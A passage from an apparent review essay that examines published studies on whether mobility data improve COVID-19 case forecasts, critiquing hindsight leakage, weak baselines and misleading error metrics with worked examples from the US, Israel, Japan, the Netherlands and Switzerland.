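A more serious leak occurs when the model uses mobility data from after the forecast date. *Forecasting with regression*, a textbook chapter, distinguishes ex-ante forecasts, which use only information available in advance, from ex-post forecasts, which use later values of the predictors. The distinction makes no difference for a predictor such as the day of the week, which is known in advance, but it matters for mobility because next week's movement is unknown when the forecast is made.

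Suppose, as in the earlier example, that each infection causes 1.3 others, but that the government announces a lockdown three days after the forecast date and each infection then causes only 0.8 others. Reported cases lag infections by ten days, so they grow until day 13 and then shrink. By day 28 they are back at about their starting level, while the case-only projection is 4.3 times that level. A model that uses the movement observed during those four weeks could get day 28 exactly right. With data only up to the forecast date, the same model would also project 4.3 times the starting level, because movement had not yet changed. Mobility data would therefore add nothing to a real forecast, but a study that gave the model the later movement data would appear to show that mobility data removed the whole error, when the improvement came from knowing about the lockdown in advance.

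Some well-known results rely on mobility data that would not have been available when the forecast was made. *Public mobility data enables COVID-19 forecasting and management* (Ilin, Annan-Phan and colleagues, 2021) reports much smaller errors with mobility than without it up to ten days ahead, but its forecasts used the mobility levels observed during the forecast period.

In *Scenario design for infectious disease projections*, Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) call a forecast an unconditional prediction and a scenario projection a conditional one, which states what would happen if certain conditions held. A health minister considering a lockdown needs the conditional kind. The British government's pandemic modelling group, whose terms appear in *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, also distinguishes projections, which assume that present conditions continue, from scenarios, which assume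 a particular change in them. A model run on observed future movement is a scenario whose assumed movement actually occurred. Its error doesn't show how accurate a forecast would be, because the forecaster would not have known which scenario to pick.

Runge and colleagues point out that a set of scenarios can become a forecast if someone assigns a probability to each. If the forecaster in the example gives the lockdown a 30% chance, the average forecast for day 28 is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.7 × 4.3 = 3.3 times today's cases, with wide uncertainty. This forecast can be compared fairly with the case-only one.

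Other forecasters have assumed that movement stays as it is. *CPAS* (2020) describes a British system for planning hospital capacity that, by default, extends the average mobility of the last seven days into the future. Its designers thought that past data might not reflect future policy, so users can enter their own expectations instead. Other models forecast movement itself. *COVID-19: Forecasting mortality given mobility trend data* (2020) describes a model of deaths that extends the trend in Apple's mobility figures for up to four weeks. Its predictions got worse when governments introduced strong new restrictions, which is when knowing future movement would have helped most. A fair test of a mobility model includes the errors that come from predicting future movement. A model can instead use only movement from before the forecast date, but that movement is less closely linked to cases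 several weeks away.

### How hard a simple baseline is to beat

Even a test free of hindsight can overstate the value of mobility data if the case-only forecast used for comparison is poor. Suppose a county reported 100 cases last week and 130 this week, and that growth continues to 169 next week. A flat-line forecast of 130 misses by 39. If a mobility model forecasts 160, it misses by 9 and appears to remove about three quarters of the error. But a case-only forecast that extended the 30% growth from last week to this week would have predicted 169 exactly.

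There is no agreed best baseline, and *Predictive performance of multi-model ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 across European nations* warns that the choice affects the scores. *A pre-registered short-term forecasting study of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* specified a flat-line baseline in advance but later added two simple models that extrapolate from recent counts. *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research* suggests comparing results with a benchmark such as an autoregressive model that uses the previous week.

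A plain autoregressive model is a demanding standard. McDonald and colleagues found theirs competitive with many of the leading models submitted to the Forecast Hub, though it used only three recent case rates. It beat the flat-line forecast at every horizon from 7 to 21 days. Adding the best signals improved it further, but the gain over the flat line was still at most about 20% and shrank to about 10% at three weeks. The signals' benefit was less clear for whole states, where counts are less noisy and past cases predict better.

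Most of the Hub's teams did not beat even the flat line for states and territories. Lopez and colleagues found just two sets of forecasts that matched or beat it in every single one: the Hub's ensemble and LNQ-ens1, a combination of three machine-learning models whose team stopped submitting in June 2021, before the Delta wave. (Their abstract describes all 9.7 million forecasts as state-level, but about 9.4 million were for counties.)

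Lopez and colleagues sorted the weeks in each state into rising, peak, falling and low phases, using estimates of how many people each infected person went on to infect. After adjusting the scores for the number of cases and the forecast horizon, they found that most teams did worst when transmission was increasing and next worst when it was decreasing. Teams generally forecast too few cases in the rising phase and too many in the falling phase. Confident forecasts of a rise were most common for weeks that turned out to be peaks, when growth was ending.

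It seems odd that a flat line should win when cases are rising, since its central forecast is sure to be too low. It won because its intervals were wider. Suppose that a state reported 200 cases this week and will report 300 next week. The flat line gives a median of 200 and a 95% interval from 100 to 300. A team correctly expects growth and gives a median of 240, with an interval from 220 to 260. Using just the median and this one interval:

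- flat line: (½ × 100 + 0.025 × 200) / 1.5 = 37
- team: (½ × 60 + 0.025 × (40 + 40 × 40)) / 1.5 = 47

The team's median is closer, but its intervals are too narrow, which worsens its weighted interval score (WIS) more than the better median improves it. Adding mobility data could likewise move a model's median closer to the observed count without improving its WIS if the model's intervals understate the uncertainty.

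McDonald and colleagues found that their signals helped mainly when cases were flat or falling, even though a signal that runs ahead of cases should help most when they are rising. Only the Google searches improved forecasts on average during rises. To find out what each feature contributes, Lopez and colleagues recommend ablation analyses, in which researchers remove features one at a time and measure the change. They also found that most teams' scores relative to the flat line were worse in small counties than in large ones. Audits that compare the accuracy of Hub forecasts between communities should take this difference into account.

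### Massachusetts, with and without each town's own cases

The result in Ilami, Cao and Heydari's *Network Topology Matters, But Not Always* (2025) depends on the strength of the baseline. They forecast weekly cases in Massachusetts towns from 13 April 2020 to 16 April 2021, using SafeGraph's phone data and official case counts. For each week they built a network in which each town is a point and each link records how many phones moved from one town to another. A link from a town to itself records movement within that town.

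The two measures chosen from 19 candidates are the amount of movement within the town and the town's betweenness, which is high if the town lies on many of the main routes connecting other towns. A town at a junction can have high betweenness even if few people live there.

Their basic model predicts next week's cases in each town from this week's total for the state:

town's cases next week = town constant + b × statewide cases

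The mobility version adds the network measure and its product with statewide cases:

\+ c × network measure + d × (statewide cases × network measure)

The product, called an interaction, lets statewide cases have more weight in well-connected towns. A second pair of models also includes the town's own cases this week. Ilami and colleagues tested all the models by blocked cross-validation, which holds out whole blocks of time. They do not say in the main text whether the training weeks always came before the test weeks, so some models may have been trained on weeks later than those they predicted.

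The out-of-sample R² one week ahead was:

| Model | Statewide cases only | Town's own cases included |
|---|---|---|
| No mobility | 0.598 | 0.899 |
| With betweenness | 0.662 | 0.898 |
| With movement within the town | 0.706 | 0.900 |
| With betweenness and its interaction | 0.829 | 0.899 |
| With movement within the town and its interaction | 0.891 | 0.904 |

Using both measures and both interactions raised the statewide model's R² from 0.598 to 0.892, which removes 73% of the squared error. The increase from 0.899 to 0.904 removes about 5% and cuts the RMSE by less than 3%. Part of that small gain could be luck if the researchers screened their 19 measures on the same weeks they used for the final scores. Each town's latest case count alone did slightly better than the statewide total combined with a year of phone data.

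The gain is also large partly because the basic model is weak. Its estimate of b is 0.003 for every town, so when the state reports 10,000 more cases, the model adds 30 to its forecast for both Boston and a village. The town constant cannot correct this because it does not change as cases rise. The interactions let the forecast grow faster in some towns than in others. Large towns have more phones moving within them, so movement within a town is partly a measure of its population. Multiplying statewide cases by each town's share of the population might have produced much of the same gain without any phone data, but the main comparison does not include such a baseline.

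Ilami and colleagues explain the contrast between the two columns with some algebra. After they subtract each town's average, the model is:

town's cases next week = φ × town's cases now + η × statewide cases × network position + error

Statewide cases are the same for every town in a given week, so on their own they can't explain why one town will have more cases than another. Network position differs between towns, so it can help explain this. If the baseline leaves out each town's own cases, the improvement from adding position will reflect every difference between towns that correlates with it. Once the baseline includes those cases, position can improve the forecast only by adding information that current cases don't already provide. A busy hub that has been importing infections for weeks, for example, already has a high case count, which provides most of the information about its position.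 If position and current cases have a correlation of r across towns, only 1 − r² of the variation in position is left to improve the forecast, or about 10% when r is 0.95.

The same algebra implies that position matters more when statewide cases are high. The results by phase, which all leave out the towns' own cases, only partly agree. Adding mobility raised R² from 0.533 to 0.866 in the first wave, removing 71% of the squared error. It raised R² from 0.813 to 0.920 in the second wave, removing 57%, and from 0.730 to 0.881 in the quieter periods, removing 56%. Ilami and colleagues conclude that mobility helps most during waves, but nearly all of the difference between waves and quieter periods comes from the first wave.

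They also simulated an epidemic on an artificial network, with people moving between towns and infecting one another. Again, mobility helped greatly when the model had only the overall case count, raising R² from 0.551 to 0.880. When each town's own cases were included, the model without mobility did best, at 0.865. One mobility version fitted the simulated data better than that model (0.898 against 0.888) but scored only 0.821 out of sample, so judging the models by fit would have shown a false gain. The simulation supports the algebra but gives little indication of the size of the effect in a real epidemic. The researchers could follow the simulated infections directly, whereas real infections reach the case counts late, and that delay is much of the reason people hope mobility data will help.

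Their practical advice is to use mobility networks where local case counts are missing, coarse or delayed, and otherwise to rely on the counts. For one-week forecasts the evidence supports this, at least in one state in the first year of the pandemic. Longer horizons are another matter. The R² values for up to four weeks are:

| Weeks ahead | Statewide cases only | With betweenness and its interaction | With movement within the town and its interaction |
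|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.598 | 0.829 | 0.891 |
| 2 | 0.567 | 0.720 | 0.783 |
| 3 | 0.528 | 0.712 | 0.796 |
| 4 | 0.539 | 0.690 | 0.741 |

None of these models includes the town's own cases. In the main text, Ilami and colleagues give results with local case histories only for one week ahead, when past cases predict best and mobility's ten-day lead helps least. These results don't show whether mobility would improve a forecast based on the town's own cases by more than half a percentage point at two weeks, when its lead should begin to matter.

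## Forecasts that use how much people move within an area

Many forecasters give their models one mobility index per area, such as time spent at home in a county or the distance its residents travel. Among these studies, Ilin and colleagues report some of the largest gains in accuracy. For Los Angeles, their model without mobility data projected 30,716 confirmed cases by 15 April 2020. With mobility data it projected 12,650, and the observed total was 10,496. Adding mobility data thus reduced the error by 89%, from 20,220 cases to 2,154.

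### Ten-day forecasts in the first wave

The model predicts how fast the cumulative case count grows each day. In outline:

growth on day t = constant for the place + weekday effect + Σ g(k) × mobility(t − k)

Growth is the log of the total on day t minus the log of the total on the day before, and g(k) is the estimated effect of movement k days earlier, for k up to 21. The fitting gives each day its own weight, so the researchers don't have to choose a single lag. To forecast the total, they add up the daily growth rates and multiply the latest total by the exponential of the sum. For example, growth of 0.05 a day for ten days multiplies the total by e^0.5, or about 1.65.

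Ilin and colleagues fitted this model to US counties, Italian provinces, Chinese prefectures and whole countries. Each time, they also fitted an otherwise identical model without mobility data. The table shows the median percentage error in the forecast total. A positive figure means the forecast was too high.

| Places | 7 days, with mobility | 7 days, without | 10 days, with mobility | 10 days, without |
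|---|---|---|---|---|
| US counties | 11% | 37% | 21% | 79% |
| Italian provinces | −2% | 74% | 13% | 168% |
| Chinese prefectures | 6% | 28% | 131% | 129% |
| Countries | 10% | 17% | 15% | 31% |

Only the ten-day forecasts for China show no gain. The researchers think their model misses some of what reduced transmission there.

Much of the gap elsewhere probably comes from a weak baseline. From the paper's description, the model without mobility data seems to use little more than each place's average growth rate, and Ilin and colleagues note that its forecasts were consistently too high. Suppose a county's total grew by 25% a day two weeks ago and 8% a day last week, and will grow by 5% a day over the next ten days. The true total will then be 1.6 times today's. A forecast using the two-week average of 16.5% would give 4.6 times today's total, almost three times the true figure, as in Los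 Angeles. A forecast using only last week's rate, which also needs no mobility data, would give 2.2 times today's total, about a third too high.

Using cumulative totals adds to the problem, because their growth rate falls even when the number of new cases per day is constant. A county with 100 new cases every day grows by 10% when its total is 1,000 and by 5% when its total is 2,000. Any series that dropped during March 2020, as movement did, would help a model follow that decline. Cumulative totals also make errors look smaller. If a county's total rises from 6,000 to 10,000, a forecast of 12,000 is 20% too high for the total but 50% too high for new cases.

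Ilin and colleagues also averaged each place's forecasts over all dates before they calculated the error, so overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. This favours the mobility version, because the baseline's errors were nearly always in the same direction.

The forecasts also seem to have used movement data from after the forecast date, as the methods section describes, although the results section mentions only the 21 days before it. In the fitted worldwide model, a 5% rise in time at home on the forecast date lowers the total ten days later by 17.5%, and a 20% rise lowers it by 54%. Ilin and colleagues estimate that restrictions raised time at home by 24 to 28% in France, Italy and the United States. Using later movement data could therefore more than halve a ten-day forecast made just before a lockdown. It probably mattered much less for Los Angeles in April, since trips had levelled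 off by then in most of the large counties that Badr and colleagues studied.

Mobility data clearly helped this model detect the slowdown of spring 2020. But the case counts also showed it, and the baseline made little use of them.

### One week ahead in Israel

Guan, Dery and colleagues (2021) used a more demanding baseline in *Early detection of COVID-19 outbreaks using human mobility data*. They forecast average daily new cases over the next seven days in Israeli districts, using trip data from more than three million customers of a mobile operator. Adding mobility data lowered the RMSE by 17%, from 5.8 to 4.8 daily cases per 100,000 people. It also raised the share of forecasts that fell in the correct severity tier, out of five, from 62% to 78%.

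Guan and colleagues refitted their regressions every day on past data and tested them in November and December 2020. The mobility inputs cover the previous seven days, so the forecasts for November use no future movement. The operator's data ended on 30 November, so for December they estimated movement from earlier dates with similar restrictions. The results for December, half of the test period, therefore cannot show what up-to-date phone records would have added to the forecasts.

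Nor did they compare the same model with and without one term. They tried 54 combinations of predictors, then compared the best one that included mobility with the best one that did not. The winning mobility predictor was:

excess internal movement = Σ active cases × (trips within the district − normal trips)

The sum covers the past seven days, and normal trips are the February 2020 average for that weekday. Suppose a district has 100 active cases and 200 fewer trips than normal on each of the seven days. Its score is −140,000. If active cases double and trips stay the same, the score doubles to −280,000. The predictor therefore adds information about recent cases as well as movement, so it could improve the forecasts even if the number of trips never changed. Comparing the forecasts with a baseline that included active cases would show how much of the 17% came from the trips.

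Guan and colleagues chose the predictors by their accuracy in seven districts and reported results for seven other districts over the same two months. Most districts had similar trends, so this was an easier test than forecasting a later period would have been.

### Neural networks in five countries

Neural networks can learn relationships that a linear regression would miss, such as movement mattering only above some level. Jiao, Wang and colleagues tested one on weekly cases in Japan's 47 prefectures in *Spatio-temporal epidemic forecasting using mobility data with LSTM networks and attention mechanism* (2025). Their model combines a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward along a series, with an attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each past week. One version used cases and hospital admissions, and an otherwise identical version added Google's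 six mobility categories.

In this comparison, the network doesn't require data on future movement because it forecasts mobility along with cases and admissions. It forecasts all three for the next week from the past three weeks of data, then uses those forecasts as inputs for the week after. By the fourth week it relies entirely on forecast movement, so its errors include any mistakes in predicting how people would move.

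The version without mobility data had a slightly lower percentage error one week ahead, but the version with it had a lower median percentage error at two, three and four weeks. This fits the idea that changes in movement come about ten days before changes in reported cases. On RMSE, the mobility version did better in the first week too. When Jiao and colleagues removed the mobility categories one at a time, the errors generally rose.

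The evidence covers only 12 weeks, from 25 July to 16 October 2021, and a single wave. Each prefecture has nine forecasts at each horizon, and the 47 prefectures' results are far from independent because their waves overlapped. The network was less accurate when cases were rising fast than when they were falling. The study compares it only with similar networks, so it does not show whether a simple autoregressive model would have done as well.

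Nazir, Shorfuzzaman and colleagues (2026) also ran the same model with and without mobility data in *Forecasting COVID-19 new cases using NBEATS deep learning and mobility data*. Their model, N-BEATS, is a chain of small neural networks, each of which fits part of a series and passes the remainder to the next. They applied it to daily cases in the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil and Russia, with nine mobility series from Apple and Google, and concluded that mobility data provide "substantial value".

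Their tables do not support this. They give RMSEs for four countries, two periods, two ways of splitting the data and 13 settings of a "time step", which seems to be the length of the case history that the model uses. This allows 208 comparisons between the versions with and without mobility data, and the mobility version has the lower error in 74 of them (36%). When the researchers trained on the first 70% of a period and tested on the rest, mobility data lowered the error in 57 of 104 comparisons. When they cut each period into two halves and trained and tested within each half, it did so in 17 of 104. The difference may arise because nine extra inputs are harder to learn from when the training series is short.

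One failed run also distorts the US results. Over the full period, with the 70:30 split, the model without mobility had an RMSE of 5.7 million cases a day at one setting, against 82,000 with mobility. That run makes mobility appear to cut the average US error across the 13 settings by 82%, while the median error falls by only 12%. Nazir and colleagues did not test whether the differences were statistically significant.

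A forecast can also score well because its target is easy to predict. *Improving prediction of COVID-19 evolution by fusing epidemiological and mobility data* (García-Cremades, Morales-García and colleagues, 2021) reports an R² of 0.93 for forecasts of Spain's 14-day incidence. Each day's figure shares 13 of its 14 days with the previous day's, so much of the next day's value is already known. This R² is also a squared correlation, which can be high even if every forecast is too low.

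### Ten mobility series in US counties

Abrar and colleagues ran the broadest test, fitting separate models for each county, using ten mobility series. Nine are those described earlier, and the tenth is SafeGraph's count of trips within each county. They used each series in a linear regression and an ARIMA model, and trained both on a long and a short window. For the regressions, the long window was the first 70% of days, which left roughly mid-September to the end of November 2020 for testing. For the ARIMA models, it started at that length and grew by one day at a time. The short window was always the latest 60 days.

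A county counts as improved if mobility data raised the correlation between its forecast and reported cases. The table shows averages over the ten series and both kinds of model. The median gains include only the improved counties.

| Days ahead | Counties improved, long window | Counties improved, short window | Median gain, long window | Median gain, short window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 16% | 0.000 | 0.002 |
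| 7 | 43% | 31% | 0.007 | 0.017 |
| 14 | 47% | 41% | 0.017 | 0.032 |
| 21 | 50% | 47% | 0.029 | 0.048 |
| 28 | 50% | 49% | 0.044 | 0.061 |

The best single combination improved forecasts in 60% of counties. Abrar and colleagues call a county's decision whether to buy the data "essentially a coin flip".

Even that may be too favourable, because a useless series would also improve forecasts in some counties by luck. It would help in up to half of them, and usually in fewer, because fitting a model to noise tends to make its forecasts worse. The 50% at three and four weeks is therefore no better than a useless series could achieve. At one day, with a short window, mobility data did not help in five counties out of six.

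The figure of 60% could be due to chance, because neighbouring counties share the same waves of infection and because it is the best result from 100 combinations of series, model and horizon. Chance alone would rarely produce 60% in 3,000 independent counties. But if the 3,000 provided only as much independent information as 50, the standard error would be seven percentage points, and 60% would not be unusual.

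The median gains are hard to interpret because they leave out every county where results got worse. A useless series might change the correlation in six counties by −0.09, −0.06, −0.03, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.09. The average change is zero, but the median among the three improved counties is 0.06, the same as the largest figure in the table. When half of all counties improve and half get worse, the median change across all of them is about zero.

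The gains are also largest at the horizons where the forecasts are least useful. With the long window, the regressions' average correlation with reported cases fell from 0.95 at one day to 0.37 at 14 days and 0.12 at 28 days. Adding 0.04 to a correlation of 0.12 still leaves a forecast that is almost useless for predicting cases.

These regressions do poorly at long horizons partly because they see only one past case figure. Suppose a county's weekly cases rise and fall through 20, 60, 100, 60 and 20. The pairs of weeks two apart are 20 and 100, 60 and 60, and 100 and 20, which a straight line fits exactly:

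cases in two weeks = 120 − cases now

The model has learned that high case counts are followed by low ones, so when the next wave reaches 100 cases and is still growing, it forecasts 20. Almost any series that rises with the new wave could improve on that forecast.

The longer horizons have another problem. With the fixed ten-day lag that Abrar and colleagues describe, the regressions use movement from these dates:

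| Days ahead | Date of the movement data |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9 days before the forecast |
| 7 | 3 days before the forecast |
| 14 | 4 days after the forecast |
| 21 | 11 days after the forecast |
| 28 | 18 days after the forecast |

Mobility data improved forecasts in the most counties at the three horizons that used movement recorded after the forecast date. Even at those horizons, it helped in only about half of the counties.

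The ten-day lag is also effectively only seven days, because the case figure is an average over the seven days up to the target date, and the middle of that period is three days before the target. In 2020, the average delay from infection to report was about ten to twelve days, so a longer lag might have revealed more in the same data.

Mobility data improved the regressions in more counties than it improved the ARIMA models. Averaged over both windows, it improved the regressions in 54% of counties and the ARIMA models in 45% at 28 days, compared with 40% and 17% at one day. ARIMA models can use several recent values, so they probably get more information from past cases, which leaves less for mobility data to add. Each town's own case count had a similar effect in Massachusetts. Abrar and colleagues recommend regressions partly because more counties improve, but a model that improves more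 from a weaker baseline doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate forecast.

Which company supplied the mobility data made little difference. Google's data improved forecasts in 54% of the 990 counties it covers, the largest share of any company, but had the smallest median gain, 0.013. Apple's improved forecasts in the smallest share of counties, 38%, but had the largest median gain, 0.034. When Google was excluded, the differences between companies in the share of counties improved were not statistically significant.

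### Two good months in 2020

*Systematic analysis of the effectiveness of adding human mobility data*, a later paper by the same four researchers, looks at when mobility data helped. It covers the ten series again, using linear regressions trained on 60 days at a time and forecasts from 17 May 2020 onwards. This time, the researchers scored the forecasts by calculating a rank correlation for each of 170 days, which measures how closely the forecast order of the counties, from most cases to fewest, matches the actual order.

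Adding mobility made no real difference to next-day forecasts. At the longer horizons, the results fall into four periods:

- Until early June, the forecasts were worse with mobility data.
- From mid-June to mid-August they were better. The rank correlation rose by up to about 0.3 with Apple's or Google's data, 0.2 with Descartes Labs' data or SafeGraph's flows, and 0.1 with SafeGraph's visits to places.
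- From then until October, mobility data made no difference or did harm.
- After 1 October there were gains again, mostly below 0.1, though visits to schools helped more.

The researchers link this to earlier findings, such as Badr and Gardner's, that movement stopped tracking cases after April. But the dates fit this explanation poorly. Mobility data made the late-May forecasts worse, even though the models were trained mostly on data from March, April and early May, when movement tracked cases most closely.

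A weak baseline may better explain the good months. A gain of 0.3 means the baseline's correlation was 0.7 or lower, yet ranking counties should be fairly easy, since populous counties nearly always report more cases than small ones. Regressions trained across a spring peak may have learned that high counts lead to low ones, as in the example above, and then predicted poorly when cases rose again in summer. Mobility data could then have helped by partly correcting a bad model. Comparing the forecasts with a ranking of counties by their latest case counts would test this.

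The gains were largest at the longest horizons, where the same fixed lag seems to give the models movement data from after the forecast date.

### Average gains and local gains

An average across areas can mislead a health department that needs to know whether mobility data will improve the forecast for its own area. Suppose three counties have RMSEs of 1,000, 50 and 50 cases without mobility data, and 800, 60 and 60 with it. The average error falls by 16%, about as much as in Israel, although the forecasts get worse in two of the three counties. Guan and colleagues used cases per 100,000 people, which prevents large places from dominating the average in this way, but a big gain in one district can still hide small losses in several others.

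Ilin and colleagues found that the median US county had a much smaller error with mobility data, but the median is little guide to counties far from the middle. In Japan, Jiao and colleagues found more very large errors in the less populous prefectures, especially three and four weeks ahead. They suspect that noisier mobility data in rural areas is one reason. In the United States, Abrar and colleagues found that the gain from mobility data varied with a county's demographics.

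A county could run its model with and without mobility data and switch to the mobility version once it had proved more accurate, but this would have been slow in the summer of 2020. A four-week forecast made in mid-June could not be scored until mid-July. Collecting another four weeks of scores, enough for a first comparison, would have taken until mid-August, when the gains from mobility data across US counties disappeared.

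## Forecasts that use trips between places and transport records

A mobility index shows how much people move but not where they have been. If a town has no cases, a model that multiplies the town's cases by a growth rate will forecast zero for every week ahead, whatever the index is. Data on trips between places can help because they connect the town to places where the virus is already spreading. Forecasters have taken these data from phone records, commuting statistics, tickets and vehicle counts.

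### Two regions and a flow of trips

The simplest model has a region A with few infections and a region B with many:

infections in A, next generation = R × (infections in A + imports)

imports = trips from B to A × infections in B / population of B

R is the number of people each infected person infects, and the second line assumes that travellers are as likely to be infected as anyone else in B. Suppose R is 1.3 in both regions, a generation lasts five days, and B has a million residents and 1,000 current infections. If people make 10,000 trips from B to A per generation, about ten infected visitors arrive in the first generation, and more arrive later as infections in B grow. The table gives new infections in A after 15 days. For simplicity, the calculation assumes visitors spread the virus as much as residents do and ignores trips from A to B.

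| Infections in A today | Model without trips | Model with trips | With half as many trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 70 | 37 |
| 50 | 110 | 176 | 143 |
| 500 | 1,099 | 1,164 | 1,131 |

Without trips, the model's forecast is 94% too low when A has two infections but only 6% too low when A has 500, because local spread then produces nearly all the new infections.

Ignoring imports can also make a forecast too high. In the first row, infections in A rise from 2 to about 16 in one generation. A forecaster who assumed this growth was local would expect roughly 122 in the next generation, but the model that includes trips gives 37.

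Most of the extra information in this example is B's case count. A forecaster without trip data could still use that count, and could estimate the trips from distance and population or just add a share of the national total. Trip data are useful only if they improve the forecast more than these simpler substitutes do.

### Dutch municipalities, with and without commuters

Schoot Uiterkamp, Gösgens and colleagues (2022), in *The role of inter-regional mobility in forecasting SARS-CoV-2 transmission*, ran the same model of the 355 municipalities of the Netherlands with and without trips between them. The model divides each municipality's population into people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered. It has one transmission rate for contacts within a municipality and another for contacts that involve travel, and the version without trips sets the travel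 rate to zero. The trips are commutes, which the researchers estimated from pre-pandemic records of where people live and work and from Google's figures for the change in workplace visits.

They first compared how well the two versions fit each day's infections from July to December 2020, using the Akaike information criterion (AIC):

AIC = 2 × number of estimated parameters − 2 × log-likelihood

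A lower AIC is better. The likelihood measures how probable the observed data are under the model, and the first term penalizes extra parameters. The mobility version has one more parameter, so its AIC should be about 2 higher if including commuting doesn't improve the fit. Before the partial lockdown of 14 October, its AIC was generally more than 10 lower, which means the data were at least 400 times as probable with commuting as without. For the rest of the year, it was mostly between 10 lower and 2.5 higher, so commuting often made little difference.

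Forecasts of the number of infections reported over the next 14 days show a similar pattern. On most dates, the average error was smaller when the forecasts included commuting. After the rules became stricter on 4 November, the errors were practically the same with and without it. Over the whole half-year, including commuting reduced the average error in 319 municipalities (90%). It tended to help more in places with many incoming commuters per resident (r = 0.56). It also improved the forecast ranking of municipalities by number of infections, except in November and December.

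Ninety per cent is far better than the figure of about half that Abrar and colleagues found for US counties, but the baseline was easy to beat. It assumes the same local transmission rate in all 355 municipalities and no travel between them, so a municipality with no infected residents gets a forecast of zero for the whole fortnight. Giving each municipality a small share of the national infections would fix that without commuting data, but the study does not include such a version.

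Schoot Uiterkamp and colleagues link the smaller gains after mid-October to the government's strong advice to work from home. Based on the two-region model, the wider spread of the virus may also have reduced the gains. Imports mattered in July and August, when many municipalities had few or no cases. By the autumn, the virus was widespread, so imports would have mattered less even if everyone had kept commuting. Both changes happened at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate in the Dutch data.

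Changes in COVID-19 measures caused larger errors than leaving out commuters did. The forecasts use transmission rates from the previous week or two, so accuracy fell in the week after new measures and recovered the week after that. The forecast for 21 October to 4 November, made a week after the partial lockdown, had large errors across much of the country, while the one for 11 to 25 November was fairly accurate. The five municipalities with the largest average errors were all in the "Bible belt", a strip of strongly Protestant communities where people may have more contacts than the single national rate allows for.

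### A Swiss model built on phone trips

*Predicting COVID-19 Spread from Large-Scale Mobility Data* (Schwabe, Persson and Feuerriegel, 2021) used the same 1.5 billion Swisscom trips as Persson and colleagues to forecast daily cases in the 26 Swiss cantons 5 to 21 days ahead. The forecasts covered the first wave, from 24 February to 26 April 2020.

Their model is a Hawkes process, in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Researchers also use such models for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Here the events are cases:

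expected cases on day t = R(t) × Σ φ(k) × [cases(t − k) + α × imports(t − k)]

φ(k) is the share of new cases that appear k days after the case that caused them, with an average delay of about 5.5 days. Imports are calculated as in the two-region model and summed over all other cantons, and α is the weight of an imported case relative to a local one. R(t) depends on the day's maximum temperature and on trips within the canton, which are split into commuting and other journeys, and into train, motorway and other road travel. The fitting method shrinks the weights of unhelpful inputs towards zero.

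The table gives the RMSE in daily cases per canton, averaged over cantons and horizons.

| Version | RMSE |
|---|---|
| Full model | 13.34 |
| Without imports from other cantons | 13.69 |
| Without temperature | 13.76 |
| Google's mobility data, without imports | 14.75 |
| Best rival model, a neural network | 15.41 |

Schwabe and colleagues report a 15.5% improvement over the best competing model. This means the competing model's error was 15.5% larger than their model's, which is equivalent to a 13% reduction in error. The competing models also used mobility data, so the comparison shows that their model used the data better, but it doesn't show that mobility data improves on forecasts made from past cases alone.

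The version with Google's data also lacks the import term, because Google's public data contain no trips between cantons. When neither version includes imports, the error is 7% lower with Swisscom's trips (13.69) than with Google's data (14.75). Adding imports to the Swisscom version reduces the error by another 2.6%, slightly less than temperature does. Most of the advantage over Google's data therefore comes from a better measure of movement within cantons, which a mobility index could also provide.

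A small effect from imported cases is plausible because most of the study period came after the virus had reached many cantons. The daily case count peaked at 1,455 on 23 March.

A real forecast might not have achieved even these gains. The researchers tested the model by leaving out one canton at a time rather than later dates, so it could learn the shape of the wave from the other 25 cantons. From their description, they also seem to have recalculated R for each future day using that day's trips and temperature. The error hardly changed between 5 and 21 days ahead, which is unusual for a forecast but easier to explain if the model had data on when people stopped travelling. The forecasts for Geneva were still too low, because cases there peaked much longer after trips fell than in other cantons.

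### How detailed the trip data need to be

Daily trip counts for every pair of counties are expensive and hard to obtain. *Characterizing US Spatial Connectivity and Implications for Geographical Disease Dynamics* (Pullano, Alvarez-Zuzek and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a model of the virus's spread across the United States needs them. The study used SafeGraph's phone data for January 2019 to March 2021 and left out the smallest counties.

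In April 2020, daily visits fell from about 45 million to 25 million, and the average county was linked to 23% fewer counties than a year earlier. The pattern of connections was otherwise stable, even in November 2020, when officials again advised people to keep apart. A gravity model, which estimates trips from the populations of two places and the distance between them, reproduced the ranking of the links moderately well (rank correlation 0.62).

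Pullano and colleagues then simulated the first wave and compared when each county reached ten cases in the model and in reality. Real trip flows gave a better fit than random links between counties. A fixed network did about as well as one that changed over time. After March, when infections were already widespread, random links did about as well as real ones.

The fixed network probably did well because exponential growth makes arrival times depend only weakly on the number of trips. If infections elsewhere double every three days and trips are halved, the same number of imports arrives only three days later. But a three-day delay also means half as many cases on any given date, so a fixed network that predicts arrival times well could still forecast case numbers poorly. The simulations covered the same months used to fit the model, so they didn't test forecasts.

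Geographic detail made more difference than daily updates. The researchers averaged the links within states, within federal health regions and within 104 clusters of closely connected counties. In the results, all three versions did about as well as random links, although the abstract describes fixed data for clusters as effective. A forecaster could therefore do better with an old table of trips between counties than with a daily feed for whole states, at least at the start of an epidemic. The researchers caution that the pattern may have been so stable because US restrictions were mild, and that their findings don't apply to later stages of the pandemic.

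*Behavior-driven forecasts of neighborhood-level COVID-19 spread in New York City* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) forecasts cases in 42 neighbourhoods, using an epidemic model with phone data on visits to restaurants, shops and entertainment venues. The model also makes transmission easier in winter, when drier air helps the virus survive. Columbia's Mailman School of Public Health says in its summary, *Foot Traffic Can Predict COVID-19 Spread in New York City Neighborhoods*, that the model beat traditional methods and that crowded indoor places, especially restaurants and bars, played a large part in the early spread. The summary gives no error figures. Unless the traditional methods also included the winter effect, some of the improvement may have come from that effect rather than from the visit data.

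### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network treats places as points connected by links. Each place starts with a list of numbers, such as its cases over the past 14 days. The network averages the numbers of the places linked to it, giving more weight to stronger links, and combines the result with the place's own numbers. If a town gets three quarters of its visitors from a city with 100 cases and a quarter from one with 20, the average is 80. Repeating this step brings in information from places two links away. The links can come from trip flows or distances, or the network can learn them from the data. Another component usually tracks changes over time. A graph neural network is more flexible than the two-region formula, but it has to learn thousands of parameters from a short epidemic.

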